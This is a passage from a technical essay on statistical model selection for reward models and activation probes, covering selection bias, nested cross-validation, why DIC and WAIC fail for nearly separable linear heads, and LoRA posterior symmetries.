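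Researchers often use the same public benchmarks to choose reward models and to report their accuracy. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released about 40,000 human preference judgements and trained nine Bradley–Terry reward models on different parts of them. The highest accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark was 82.4%, from a model trained on the multilingual data, and the highest on JudgeBench was 73.7%, from one trained on the English data. They then used scores on these two benchmarks to choose those two models for training chatbots, so the published scores are validation scores, not test scores.

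Wang and colleagues compared the two chatbots with one trained using an older reward model, on three benchmarks that had played no part in the choice. The chatbot trained with the English reward model came first on all three benchmarks. The one trained with the multilingual reward model came last on all three, although that reward model had the highest RM-Bench score. On Arena Hard, one of the three benchmarks, the English reward model's chatbot scored 87.0, the older reward model's 80.7 and the multilingual reward model's 69.8.

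In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) adapted their validation method to the amount of data. They trained probes on 113 classification datasets and tried ten settings for each kind of probe. With more than 128 examples, they used 80% for training and 20% for validation. With 13 to 128, they used six-fold cross-validation, and with 4 to 12, they left out two examples at a time. With three or fewer, they had to choose settings by their fit to the training data. They then picked the kind of probe with the best validation score and reported its score on a separate test set.

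Kantamneni and colleagues mainly tested whether it helps to add probes built on sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's activations using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. With plenty of balanced data, one of these probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding them to the pool made the average test score slightly worse, so a larger pool can lead to a worse choice. The researchers also acknowledge a slight leak, because they used test scores to decide which autoencoders to study and how many features to use. Those decisions relied on trends across many datasets, so the effect on any one result is likely to be small.

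### The costs: labels, computing and noise

Once a team has chosen a candidate, it can still use held-out labels for training by refitting the candidate on the training and validation data together. This leaves out only the test labels, and the team could add those too if it accepts that the reported score is for a model trained on slightly less data.

Comparing 50 candidates by five-fold cross-validation takes 250 fits. That is easy with linear probes but impractical for most teams if each fit means training a large language model, so developers of large reward models tend to use a single split.

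Noise is the more serious cost. If a reward model picks the preferred response in 75% of 1,000 independent held-out pairs, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{1000}} = 0.0137,$$

or about 1.4 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from about 72.3% to 77.7%. *ResponseRank* (2025), which compares two ways of training reward models, uses 2,000 held-out samples from its main dataset, for which the standard error at the same accuracy would be about 1 point.

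Comparisons between models are more precise than this suggests if both are scored on the same pairs. Suppose two models are scored on the same 1,000 pairs, each is right 75% of the time, and on 10% of the pairs one is right and the other wrong. Only that 10% affects the difference in their accuracy, so the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.1/1000}$, or 1 percentage point. If each model were scored on a separate set of 1,000 pairs, the standard error would be 1.9 points.

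Cross-validation reduces the noise by scoring more pairs. Suppose one reward head's average loss is truly 0.01 lower than another's, and the difference between their losses has a standard deviation of 0.1 across pairs. A validation set of 200 pairs would pick the worse head about 8% of the time. Scoring all 1,000 pairs by cross-validation would cut that to 0.1%, though this figure is approximate because the folds share training data. Cawley and Talbot cite a proof that the variance of K-fold cross-validation has no unbiased estimator.

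In one experiment, Cawley and Talbot trained a classifier on 256 artificial examples and tuned two settings using validation sets of 64 examples. Depending on which 64 they drew, the chosen model ranged from severely underfitted to severely overfitted. With validation sets of 256, the chosen settings clustered much more tightly around the best ones.

DIC has similar noise when neither candidate model is a special case of the other. Its advantage over a single validation set is that it uses every label, but cross-validation does too.

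### Why the winner looks better than it is

The main objection to choosing on held-out data is that the choice biases the winner's score upward. Each candidate's validation score is unbiased, but the highest of many scores is probably high partly by chance.

de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, calculate the size of this bias for $K$ equally good models scored on the same $n$ items. When the scores are normally distributed, the winner's average score is too high by

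$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\,E\Big[\max_{k\le K} Z_k\Big],$$

where $Z_1,\dots,Z_K$ are normal variables with the same variances and correlations as the models' scores on a single item. The highest of 50 independent standard normal variables averages 2.25. So if 50 reward models were all 75% accurate and had independent errors on 1,000 pairs, the best would appear to be about $2.25\times1.37=3.1$ points better than it is. Fifty candidates is not an extravagant number. The experiments in *RewardBench 2* (2025) varied the number of training epochs, the starting model and the mixture of preference data, and such choices multiply quickly.

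In practice the errors are not independent, because the models are scored on the same test items. If the 1,000 pairs happen to be easy, every score goes up, which does not help any one model win. Suppose the errors of any two models have the same correlation $\rho$. Each error then has a shared part, which averages zero and cannot affect the ranking, and an individual part, whose standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times that of the whole error. The bias shrinks by the same factor. If any two models differ in correctness on 10% of the test pairs, $\rho$ is 0.73 and the bias falls from 3.1 points to 1.6.

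| Held-out pairs | Standard error | Best of 10, independent errors | Best of 50, independent errors | Best of 50, any two differing on 10% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 4,000 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

The last three columns give the average bias in percentage points. Going from 10 candidates to 50 raises the bias by less than half, while using four times as many held-out pairs halves it. These figures are upper limits for candidates that differ in quality, because de la Pena and colleagues show that the top score exceeds the best model's true score by the most when all the models are equally good.

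The JudgeBench percentages reported by Wang and colleagues fit a test of 350 pairs, so an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 2.4 points. If nine models were equally good and had independent errors, the best scorer would land about 3.6 points above its true accuracy on average. The English model's 73.7% is 3.2 points above the average of the nine, so chance could explain much of its lead over the others. Its 6.8-point lead over the best older reward model in their comparison is harder to explain by chance.

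### The same bias in DIC and WAIC

Gelman and colleagues stress that cross-validation and information criteria share this problem. Both correct for using the data twice when they score a given model, but not for picking the model with the best score. The bias is small when there are few candidates, but choosing among a very large number can badly overfit the data.

Suppose 50 equally good reward heads, none of which contains another, are compared on 1,000 independent pairs. If the difference between any two heads' log-likelihoods on a pair has a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest DIC will average about 10 units below the mean of the 50. That gap would look at least substantial by the WinBUGS thresholds, even though every head predicts equally well. WAIC has much the same bias, because it too depends on how well each head happens to fit these pairs.

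Searching for features has a similar effect. Suppose a team has 100 useless features, unrelated to one another, and adds whichever lowers DIC the most. That feature will reduce the training deviance by about 7.7 on average. DIC's penalty is only 2, because it accounts for fitting one extra weight but not for trying 100 features. DIC therefore falls by about 5.7 on average, a substantial improvement by the WinBUGS thresholds.

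Cawley and Talbot found that both leave-one-out cross-validation and the marginal likelihood can fail in this way on real data. On 13 benchmark datasets, they compared a kernel that has a single width for all features to a more flexible kernel with a separate width for each. When they tuned the widths by leave-one-out error, the flexible kernel had the better leave-one-out score on 11 datasets but the higher test error on eight of those. On a heart disease dataset, its leave-one-out score was 13% better, but its test error was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the single-width kernel. When they tuned a related classifier by marginal likelihood, the flexible kernel had the better score on all 13 datasets and the higher test error on nine.

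These failures came from tuning as many as 60 widths on datasets of 140 to 1,300 examples. A team comparing five layers for a probe has far less opportunity to overfit its choice. For larger searches, Cawley and Talbot suggest tuning fewer settings, stopping the search early, or averaging over settings instead of picking one.

### Nested cross-validation

A separate test set removes the bias from the reported score, because luck on the validation set does not carry over to new labels. Nested cross-validation does the same for teams with too few labels to set some aside permanently. It puts one cross-validation inside another:

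1. Divide the data into outer folds, keeping each prompt's pairs together, and leave one fold out.
2. Using only the remaining data, run the entire selection procedure, including its own inner cross-validation, and refit the winner.
3. Score that winner on the outer fold that was left out.
4. Repeat for every outer fold and average the scores.

The team uses the inner scores to choose a candidate and the outer scores to measure how well candidates chosen this way predict new data. To get a model to deploy, the team runs the selection procedure once more on all the data.

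Every step that uses the labels has to happen inside the outer loop. A common mistake is to select features using the whole dataset and then cross-validate. The textbook chapter *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* explains that resampling cannot measure the effect of a selection step performed outside it. For a probe, this means repeating the choice of layer and features in every fold.

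Cawley and Talbot measured the effect of this mistake with ten-fold cross-validation on the same 13 datasets. They compared tuning two settings on all the data beforehand with tuning them separately within each fold. Tuning beforehand made the error rate look lower on every dataset, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points. The largest bias was on a breast cancer dataset, where three classifiers differed by only about 0.2 points when Cawley and Talbot evaluated them properly.

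A biased evaluation can also produce a false winner. One widely used shortcut was to tune a classifier on only the first five of a benchmark's 100 training sets, then use the median settings for all 100. When Cawley and Talbot applied this shortcut to one of three classifiers but not the other two, that classifier appeared significantly better, although there was no significant difference under proper evaluation. The shortcut made the classifier look better than it was even in a simulation with no overlap between training and test data, because taking the median of five choices hid how unreliable each one was.

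Nested cross-validation with 50 candidates and five folds at both levels takes 1,255 fits, plus 251 to choose and fit the final model. This is feasible for linear probes and reward heads, but a team training large reward models will usually have to rely on a single test set. The score on that set is unbiased only if the team does not use test results to choose between models.

Nesting the cross-validation does not improve the choice of model either. Gelman and colleagues point out that a second level of cross-validation can give an unbiased estimate of the selected model's performance, but the selection may still have overfitted the data and produced a poor model. If the candidates selected in different outer folds are very different, there are probably too few data to separate them, and the team could reasonably use the simplest of the candidates with similar scores or average their predictions.

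## Linear probes and reward heads with nearly as many parameters as examples

DIC's critics and defenders agree that its penalty is reliable only when a model's complexity is small compared with the number of independent observations. Probes and reward heads often don't meet this condition. A linear probe on a language model with 4,096-dimensional activations has 4,096 weights, and few teams have many times that number of labels. *Before the Choice* (2026), for example, trained a probe on 2,625 simulated worlds using activations with 5,376 dimensions, or about two dimensions per world.

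### One analysis for both kinds of model

A linear probe minimises the same loss as a reward head on frozen features. If $z$ is the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's, the head's loss on a pair is

$$\log\big(1+e^{-\theta^{\mathsf T}z}\big).$$

For a probe, let $y$ be $+1$ for a harmful request and $-1$ for a harmless one. The loss on a request with activations $h$ is $\log(1+e^{-y(w^{\mathsf T}h+b)})$. Let $z$ be $y$ times the vector $h$ with a 1 appended, and let $\theta$ be $w$ with $b$ appended. The loss then becomes the formula above, so anything we prove about one model holds for the other if we count the probe's intercept as an extra weight.

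The reward head must not have an intercept. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* computes every $z$ as the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's, so every pair has the same label, and a large enough intercept could fit them all regardless of the features. Features that depend only on the prompt cancel in the subtraction because they are the same for both responses.

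*Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* (2026) fits the same kind of model to tell genuine user profiles from fake ones, using embeddings with only 64 or 128 dimensions. Plummer's leverage calculation implies that a head with $k$ weights needs about $k^2$ pairs to keep DIC's average shortfall near 1 unit. That is about 4,000 pairs for 64 weights and almost 17 million for 4,096.

### How many random labels a linear model can fit

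A linear model separates its training data if some weights make $\theta^{\mathsf T}z$ positive for every example. Scaling up those weights scales up every margin, so the fitted probabilities can get as close to 1 as we like and the deviance as close to zero. If a model could do this with any labels, we can't use its training fit to judge it.

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how often it happens. Take $N$ points in $d$ dimensions, with no $d$ of them linearly dependent, and let $C(N,d)$ be the number of labellings that a hyperplane through the origin can separate. Now add a point. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to at least one labelling that includes the new one. It extends to two if a separating hyperplane can pass exactly through the new point, since a tiny tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing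 the hyperplane through a point uses up one dimension, so there are $C(N,d-1)$ labellings of this second kind, and

$$C(N+1,d)=C(N,d)+C(N,d-1), \qquad C(N,d)=2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

Three points in two dimensions have $2(1+2)=6$ separable labellings out of eight. In general, the fraction of the $2^N$ labellings of $N$ points in $d$ dimensions that are separable equals the probability of getting fewer than $d$ heads in $N-1$ tosses of a fair coin. If $N$ is no larger than $d$, this fraction is 1, so the model can fit every labelling. At $N=2d$ it is exactly one half.

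In high dimensions, the probability that a linear model can separate randomly labelled examples drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 with a small percentage increase in the number of examples. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a normal approximation that makes this probability easy to calculate. A reward head with 4,096 weights can separate 8,000 randomly labelled pairs 98% of the time, 8,192 pairs half the time, and 8,400 pairs about 1% of the time. So a team with 8,000 pairs would probably see a perfect fit even if its annotators had chosen labels at random.

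Cover also calculated how often a separable training set leaves the label of a new point ambiguous, meaning that some separating hyperplanes put the point on one side and some put it on the other. With two examples per weight, almost every new point is ambiguous. With five, about a quarter are. The calculation assumes that labels are unrelated to the features. Real labels follow a pattern, and a good training method may find it even when other separating hyperplanes exist.

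But a real pattern also makes separation easier. *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Sur and Candès, 2018) gives a formula for the limit when the features are independent and normal. At the signal strength in the paper's main simulations, where the best possible model would predict about 79% of the labels correctly, the limit is roughly three examples per weight instead of two, or about 12,500 pairs for 4,096 weights. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) notes that this transition is sharp for finite datasets too, and that finite maximum-likelihood estimates exist only when the data are not separable.

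### Why classical theory fails before separation

The usual approximations can be inaccurate even when there are too many examples to separate perfectly by label. Sur and Candès simulated 4,000 examples with 800 features, which meets the common rule of thumb of five examples per parameter. Under the classical theory behind AIC and DIC, the estimates should be nearly unbiased, with a predictable spread. Instead, the estimated weights were about 1.5 times the true ones. The estimates for useless features had a standard deviation of 4.75, against a predicted 2.66, and a test that should have found 5% of these features significant found 10.77% significant.

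The inflated weights make a model overconfident. A reward head with this bias would turn a true score gap of 1 (a 73% preference) into a gap of 1.5 (82%). Stretching every gap by the same factor leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, so the problem wouldn't show up in accuracy, but it would raise the deviance on new data.

The extra spread makes AIC admit useless features more often. Sur and Candès proved that when the number of features is a fixed fraction of the number of examples, a useless feature lowers the training deviance by the classical chi-squared amount times a fixed factor greater than 1. With ten examples per weight, their figures give a factor of 1.17, and AIC would admit a useless feature 19% of the time instead of 16%. With five, the rejection rate in their simulation implies a factor of about 1.5, and AIC would admit one about 25% of the time.

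They also cite a proof that the classical normal approximation holds if $p^2/n$ tends to zero, where $p$ is the number of features. The $k^2$ rule has the same scaling but comes from a different argument. Their results are for maximum likelihood without a penalty, so they apply to DIC only when the prior is weak.

### Ten random labels and twenty features

DIC and WAIC fail in a small example that we can work out exactly. The example has ten preference pairs, labelled by coin tosses, and a reward head with 20 features. To keep the algebra simple, we assume the ten difference vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. A model that gives every pair even odds has a deviance of $20\log 2=13.863$, and no model has a lower expected deviance on new labels.

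Give each weight a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$. Let $u_i=\theta^{\mathsf T}z_i$ be the margin on pair $i$, which is positive when the head agrees with the label. Before we see the labels, the margins are independent and normal with standard deviation $\tau$. The likelihood is the product of the $\sigma(u_i)$, so the margins stay independent in the posterior, each with density

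$$2\,\sigma(u)\,N(u;0,\tau^2),$$

where $N(u;0,\tau^2)$ is the prior density. The factor of 2 is exact, because $\sigma(u)$ averages one half over any distribution symmetric about zero.

The mean deviance is therefore

$$\bar D = 40\int \sigma(u)\log(1+e^{-u})\,N(u;0,\tau^2)\,du .$$

The product $\sigma(u)\log(1+e^{-u})$ is close to zero unless $u$ is within a few units of zero, and its integral is $\pi^2/6$. As the prior widens, its density near zero falls in proportion to $1/\tau$, so $\bar D$ approaches $26.2/\tau$. The posterior mean of each margin grows to about $0.8\tau$, so the deviance at the posterior mean goes to zero much faster. Therefore $p_D$ also approaches $26.2/\tau$, and DIC approaches $52.5/\tau$. The same method gives about $54/\tau$ for WAIC.

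| Prior standard deviation | Mean deviance | $p_D$ | DIC | WAIC | Exact leave-one-out deviance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.99 | 1.83 | 13.82 | 13.77 | 13.86 |
| 10 | 2.57 | 2.56 | 5.13 | 4.96 | 13.86 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 13.86 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 13.86 |

With a prior standard deviation of 100, the reward head's DIC is 13.3 units lower than that of coin-flipping. This difference is large enough to rule out coin-flipping under the WinBUGS thresholds, even though there was nothing for the head to learn.

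The penalty disappears because $p_D$ measures how much the deviance varies across the posterior. Once nearly every posterior draw fits the ten labels perfectly, the deviance is close to zero for those draws and barely varies. The draws still disagree strongly about new pairs, but the training deviance doesn't measure that disagreement. WAIC's variances shrink for the same reason.

The usual warning signs don't reveal the problem either. Plummer's condition that $p_D$ be far below the number of observations appears to hold, since $p_D$ is 0.26 and there are 10 observations. If we use each pair's share of $p_D$ as its leverage, Plummer's correction raises the penalty only from 0.262 to 0.270. Gelman and colleagues warn that DIC gives nonsensical results when the posterior mean summarises the posterior badly, but here the posterior mean is an ordinary set of weights that fits every label.

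Only the exact figures depend on the right angles. If the labels are separable, a wide enough prior puts almost all of the posterior on weights that separate them by large margins. The weights that separate a given labelling form a convex set, so their average separates it too, and DIC and WAIC again go to zero. For 8,000 randomly labelled pairs and 4,096 features, coin-flipping has a deviance of 11,090, but a wide enough prior would usually bring the reward head's DIC close to zero.

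### What leave-one-out and the marginal likelihood give

Leave-one-out cross-validation gives the right answer in this example. When we leave out a pair, the other nine give no information about its margin, because the vectors are at right angles. The prediction comes from the prior alone and is one half, so the total deviance is 13.863 for every $\tau$. For features in general, suppose a head trained on the other pairs gives probability $q$ to one of the left-out pair's two possible labels. The label was a coin toss, so the expected loss is $-\tfrac12\log q-\tfrac12\log(1-q)$. This is lowest at $q=\tfrac12$, where it equals $\log 2$, and it rises as the head becomes more confident in either label.

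This holds only if the team refits the model or has an exact formula. A popular shortcut estimates the leave-one-out score from the posterior draws for the full dataset, by averaging $1/\sigma(u_i)$ over the draws. In this example the true average is 2, but half of it comes from negative margins, most of them so far below zero that the posterior almost never produces them. With $\tau=100$ and 4,000 draws, the shortcut would typically repeat the error it was meant to detect, giving a total deviance of about 1 instead of 13.863.

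The marginal likelihood is also safe here, and the proof is short. For any fixed weights, the probabilities of the 1,024 possible labellings add up to 1. They still add up to 1 after we average over the prior, so the average marginal likelihood across the labellings is

$$\frac{1}{1024}\sum_{y}p(y)=\frac{1}{1024},$$

which is exactly what coin-flipping gives to every labelling. This is true for any features and any prior. In the right-angled example, each labelling individually has a marginal likelihood of 1/1,024.

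The result also limits how often a reward head can beat coin-flipping by a wide margin through chance. The ratio of the reward head's marginal likelihood to that of coin-flipping averages 1 over random labellings, so it can reach $K$ on at most one labelling in $K$. A lead of 10 units on the deviance scale is a ratio of 148, so it occurs on less than 0.7% of random labellings, whereas DIC gave the reward head a lead of 13.3 on every labelling. If the team tries 20 priors and keeps the best, the limit for a lead of 10 rises to about 14%.

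Tuning the prior with DIC or WAIC is much worse. In the table, both criteria improve at every step towards a wider prior, so a team using either to set $\tau$ would pick the widest one available. *Prior Intensified Information Criterion* (Ninomiya, 2021) describes a general version of this problem. WAIC has no penalty for choosing from a richer family of priors, so when one family contains another it "never fails to select the most complex one". The paper proposes a criterion that adds a penalty for each setting of the prior tuned on the data, and that keeps the prior's influence in the large-sample calculation instead of letting it fade. Selecting with this criterion gave better predictions than selecting with WAIC in almost all cases where the sample was not large compared with the number of parameters. Its derivation still assumes a fixed number of parameters and a growing sample, so it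 offers no guarantee for 20 weights and ten pairs.

### Ridge penalties and effective dimension

A narrow prior prevents the failure, which the wide prior caused. A model needs large weights to separate the labels with confidence, and a narrow prior makes large weights improbable. In the first row of the table, where the prior standard deviation is 1, the reward head's DIC is better by only 0.04, which is effectively a tie.

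In ordinary training, a ridge penalty serves as the prior. Adding $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the summed loss corresponds to a normal prior with $\lambda=1/\tau^2$. The penalty's strength is defined differently across papers and software. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) adds $\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the average loss over $N$ examples, so $\lambda=2N\alpha$, and tunes $\alpha$ on a development set. Some programs use $C=1/\lambda$ instead.

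To find out how many weights a penalty leaves free, compute the matrix $\tfrac14\sum_i z_iz_i^{\mathsf T}$ and its eigenvalues $e_1,e_2,\dots$. Each eigenvalue measures how firmly the data determine the weights in one direction. The effective dimension is

$$d_{\text{eff}}(\lambda)=\sum_j\frac{e_j}{e_j+\lambda}.$$

A direction counts as nearly 1 if its eigenvalue is far above $\lambda$ and as nearly 0 if it is far below. The factor of one quarter is the curvature of the logistic loss at even odds, where it is largest, so the formula errs on the side of counting too much. Here is the calculation for a head with eight features:

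| Eigenvalue | $\lambda=0.01$ | $\lambda=10$ | $\lambda=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.900 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.909 | 0.500 |
| 40 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.286 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.091 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.286 | 0.038 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.091 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.980 | 0.048 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Effective dimension | 7.88 | 3.63 | 1.83 |

The weak penalty leaves almost all eight weights free, while the strongest leaves the equivalent of fewer than two.

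The difference is much larger for a wide head. Suppose a head has 4,096 features and 2,000 training pairs, so at most 2,000 eigenvalues are above zero. Let 50 of them be 400 and the other 1,950 be 0.05. With $\lambda=0.01$, the effective dimension is 1,675 and DIC is useless. With $\lambda=10$, the effective dimension is 58. Using 58 for $k$ in the earlier formula gives an average DIC shortfall of a little under 2 units, which hardly matters when the candidates' DIC values differ by 10 or more. This calculation is only a rough guide for logistic regression.

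The effect of a given $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the activations. If a developer multiplies all the activations by 10, the eigenvalues grow by a factor of 100, and the same penalty becomes much weaker. Layers of a language model can differ in scale, so one value of $\lambda$ may give probes on two layers very different effective dimensions. Standardising the features first makes the comparison between layers fairer.

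The effective dimension doesn't depend on the labels, so it still works when $p_D$ fails. In the example with random labels, the matrix has ten eigenvalues of one quarter and ten of zero. With a prior standard deviation of 1, the effective dimension is 2.0, close to the $p_D$ of 1.83. With a standard deviation of 10, it is 9.6 against a $p_D$ of 2.56, and with 100 it is 10.0 against 0.26. A $p_D$ far below the effective dimension suggests that the model has nearly separated its training data and that the team should ignore its DIC. This can happen because the probe has fit noise or because it detects an easy property, and DIC can't distinguish these cases.

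Using fewer features has a similar effect. A team can replace the activations with their first few principal components, the directions in which they vary most. Computing these components does not use the labels, so it does not fit any noise in them. *H-Probes* (2026), which looks for tree-like structure in a 14-billion-parameter model's activations, found that its probes kept improving up to 50 components. A probe with 50 weights needs only about 2,500 examples under the $k^2$ rule. But if the property of interest lies in a direction with little variation, a probe with either few components or a strong ridge penalty will miss it.

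### Probes trained on few examples

A probe with far more weights than examples can still predict well. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm someone, and replies that followed the user's instructions. Checkervarty tested them on 14 sets of conversations not used in training and measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

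On Gemma-3-27B-IT, with prompts that described the kinds of conversation to expect, the high-stakes probes stopped making noticeable gains at 110 to 170 training examples. Three of the four sets of probes for harmful replies did so at 110 to 350, while the instruction probes needed at least 350 and some were still improving at 590. Cutting the training set from 590 to 80 examples lowered AUROC by a few hundredths for the high-stakes and harmful-reply probes and by up to 0.21 for the instruction probes.

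All these probes had thousands of weights, so the number of weights does not explain why some needed more data. Checkervarty traces most of the difference to coverage. Whatever the concept, probes reached half of the possible gain on any single kind of conversation with a median of only 7 to 11 synthetic examples of that kind. The concepts differed in how well training on one kind carried over to the others. This transfer was almost complete for high-stakes situations and weakest for instruction-following. A criterion computed on the training data cannot measure this transfer, because it is based on the assumption that new data will resemble the training data.

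The low requirements also depended on regularisation and extra labels. Checkervarty used weight decay and stopped training early based on performance on a separate development set of 290 to 1,908 examples, depending on the concept, so for the smallest training sets, most of the labels were in the development set.

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty from 1 to 10 positive examples. They kept no validation set, to simulate a team with too few examples of misbehaviour to spare any, and fixed the penalty and other settings in advance. For spam, using all 1,750 available negative examples, instead of matching their number to the positives, raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045.

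DIC may especially appeal to a team in that position because it uses every label for training, but the data would be easy to separate. Tyagi and Heimersheim also gave the rare class more weight in the loss of their linear probes. A weighted loss is no longer half the deviance, so a team using DIC would have to recompute both the deviance and the posterior without the weights. Choosing the settings beforehand, as they did, avoids the problem. They also added positives written by a language model. Doubling the number of positives this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but multiplying it by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, apparently because the probes learned the style of the generated text. DIC would count every generated example as independent evidence.

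*Before the Choice* reports clear overfitting at this scale. As the number of training worlds rose from about 218 to 421 and then 852, the probe's score on a control task that checks its sensitivity rose from 0.394 to 0.621 and then 0.752. The low first score was largely due to a shortage of data, so a team that stopped at 218 worlds might have wrongly concluded that the activations did not contain the information.

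*State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) uses both Cover's theorem and leave-one-out cross-validation to argue that a probe did not memorise its data. The probe had 53,781 parameters and learned to flag the steps at which a model must halt, from only 48 distinct questions that contained such steps. Its output layer is a linear classifier in ten dimensions, which can fit every labelling of at most 11 points. By Cover's formula, a random labelling of 48 points is separable only about once in 20,000 tries, given ten fixed features and an intercept. But the features were not fixed, because the probe's first layer, which holds nearly all of the parameters, learned them from the same data. The leave-one-out result is better evidence. The probe gave the right answer on 29 of the 48 questions (60%) when each was left out in turn, compared with the 37% expected without any information about the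 question.

### Control tasks and shuffled labels

Hewitt and Liang introduced the best-known way to check language-model probes with random labels, the control task, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes a control task for parts of speech. Each word in the vocabulary is assigned a random tag, and the whole corpus is relabelled with those tags, so "walk" has the same meaningless tag wherever it occurs. A probe can learn this task only by memorising words. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy on parts of speech.

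*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that such control tasks differ too much from language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best model for the task memorises each word's tag and guesses the most common tag for new words.

A version of the method would suit preference data in which the same response appears in several pairs. A team could give each response a random score, relabel every pair so that the higher-scoring response is the preferred one, and split the pairs into training and held-out sets in its usual way. A reward head that does well on the held-out pairs must be recognising individual responses.

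Many recent studies shuffle the labels of individual examples instead. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for probes on 13 models and got an average accuracy of 0.332 on a three-way task, compared with 0.69 to 0.91 with the real labels. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) refitted its probe to shuffled labels with the same number of principal components and ridge penalty, so that both probes were equally flexible.

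These tests can reveal mistakes such as training examples leaking into the test set, but they don't measure overfitting. When the labels are shuffled independently, every probe should score near chance on new data, whether it has ten weights or ten million. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes trained on shuffled labels had a mean AUROC of 0.488 across all layers, but the best layer reached 0.622 in one case. Picking the best of many layers caused that excess, and a team should allow for the same effect when it reports the best layer for real labels.

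More elaborate shuffles can test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would help the model when inserted into a direct answer. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control shuffled labels only among states at the same position, so position was the only real relationship left between states and labels. All 50 of the study's main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on another.

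A team should use the training data, not the held-out score, to test whether DIC is usable. The team can shuffle the labels, refit each candidate with the same prior, and compare the candidate's DIC with the deviance of coin-flipping. For a head with 50 weights, 1,000 pairs and a weak prior, coin-flipping has a deviance of 1,386. Fitting noise should lower the head's deviance by about 50 and the penalty should add about 100, so its DIC should average about 1,436. A single shuffle can differ from this by 10 or more, so the team should average over several. If the average is below 1,386, the head is scoring better than coin-flipping by fitting noise, and the team should use cross-validation for that candidate or give it a stronger penalty.

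## Reward models trained end to end

A reward head on frozen features is a logistic regression, so a team can compute its DIC, though the result is sometimes unreliable. Many developers also fine-tune the network, which makes the penalty hard to compute. DIC requires the average deviance over the posterior and the deviance at the posterior mean, but ordinary training provides only the deviance at one set of weights.

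AIC's penalty, twice the number of parameters, is too large to be useful for reward models trained end to end. This is true even with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to reduce the number of trainable parameters. LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a trainable update $BA$, the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, applied it to a model with 7 billion weights and still had about 6 million parameters to train, for which AIC's penalty would be 12 million. Coin-flipping on 100,000 preference pairs has a deviance of only 139,000, so it would have a better AIC than any reward model with that many trainable parameters, however accurate.

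Posterior draws would give a better count of effective parameters, but they take a lot of compute. Each draw is a complete set of trained weights, and computing its deviance takes one pass over the training data, so 4,000 draws take 4,000 passes.

### Weights that give the same function

Even if a team had the draws, it could not safely average them. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the output, so a layer of ten units has about 3.6 million equivalent orderings. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) describes how such permutations and rescalings give the posterior artificial peaks that all represent the same function. The 2025 proof that supports DIC requires a single best parameter value, which these networks lack.

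LoRA adds a further symmetry. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$BA = (BM^{-1})(MA),$$

so $BM^{-1}$ and $MA$ produce the same update as $B$ and $A$. As *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) explains, this covers permutations, rotations, rescalings and shears. An adapter of rank 1, where $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row, is free only in scale and sign.

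The sign alone is enough to ruin DIC, as it was for the tiny reward model with one hidden unit. If $A$ and $B$ have normal priors centred on zero and the rest of the network is fixed, the exact posterior means of both matrices are zero. The plug-in model is therefore the network before fine-tuning. Since DIC equals $2\bar D - D(\bar\theta)$, it falls as the deviance of that untrained model rises. Here are two candidates fitted to 10,000 pairs:

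| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deviance before fine-tuning | 13,863 | 12,500 |
| Mean deviance after fine-tuning | 11,000 | 10,800 |
| $p_D$ | −2,863 | −1,700 |
| DIC | 8,137 | 9,100 |

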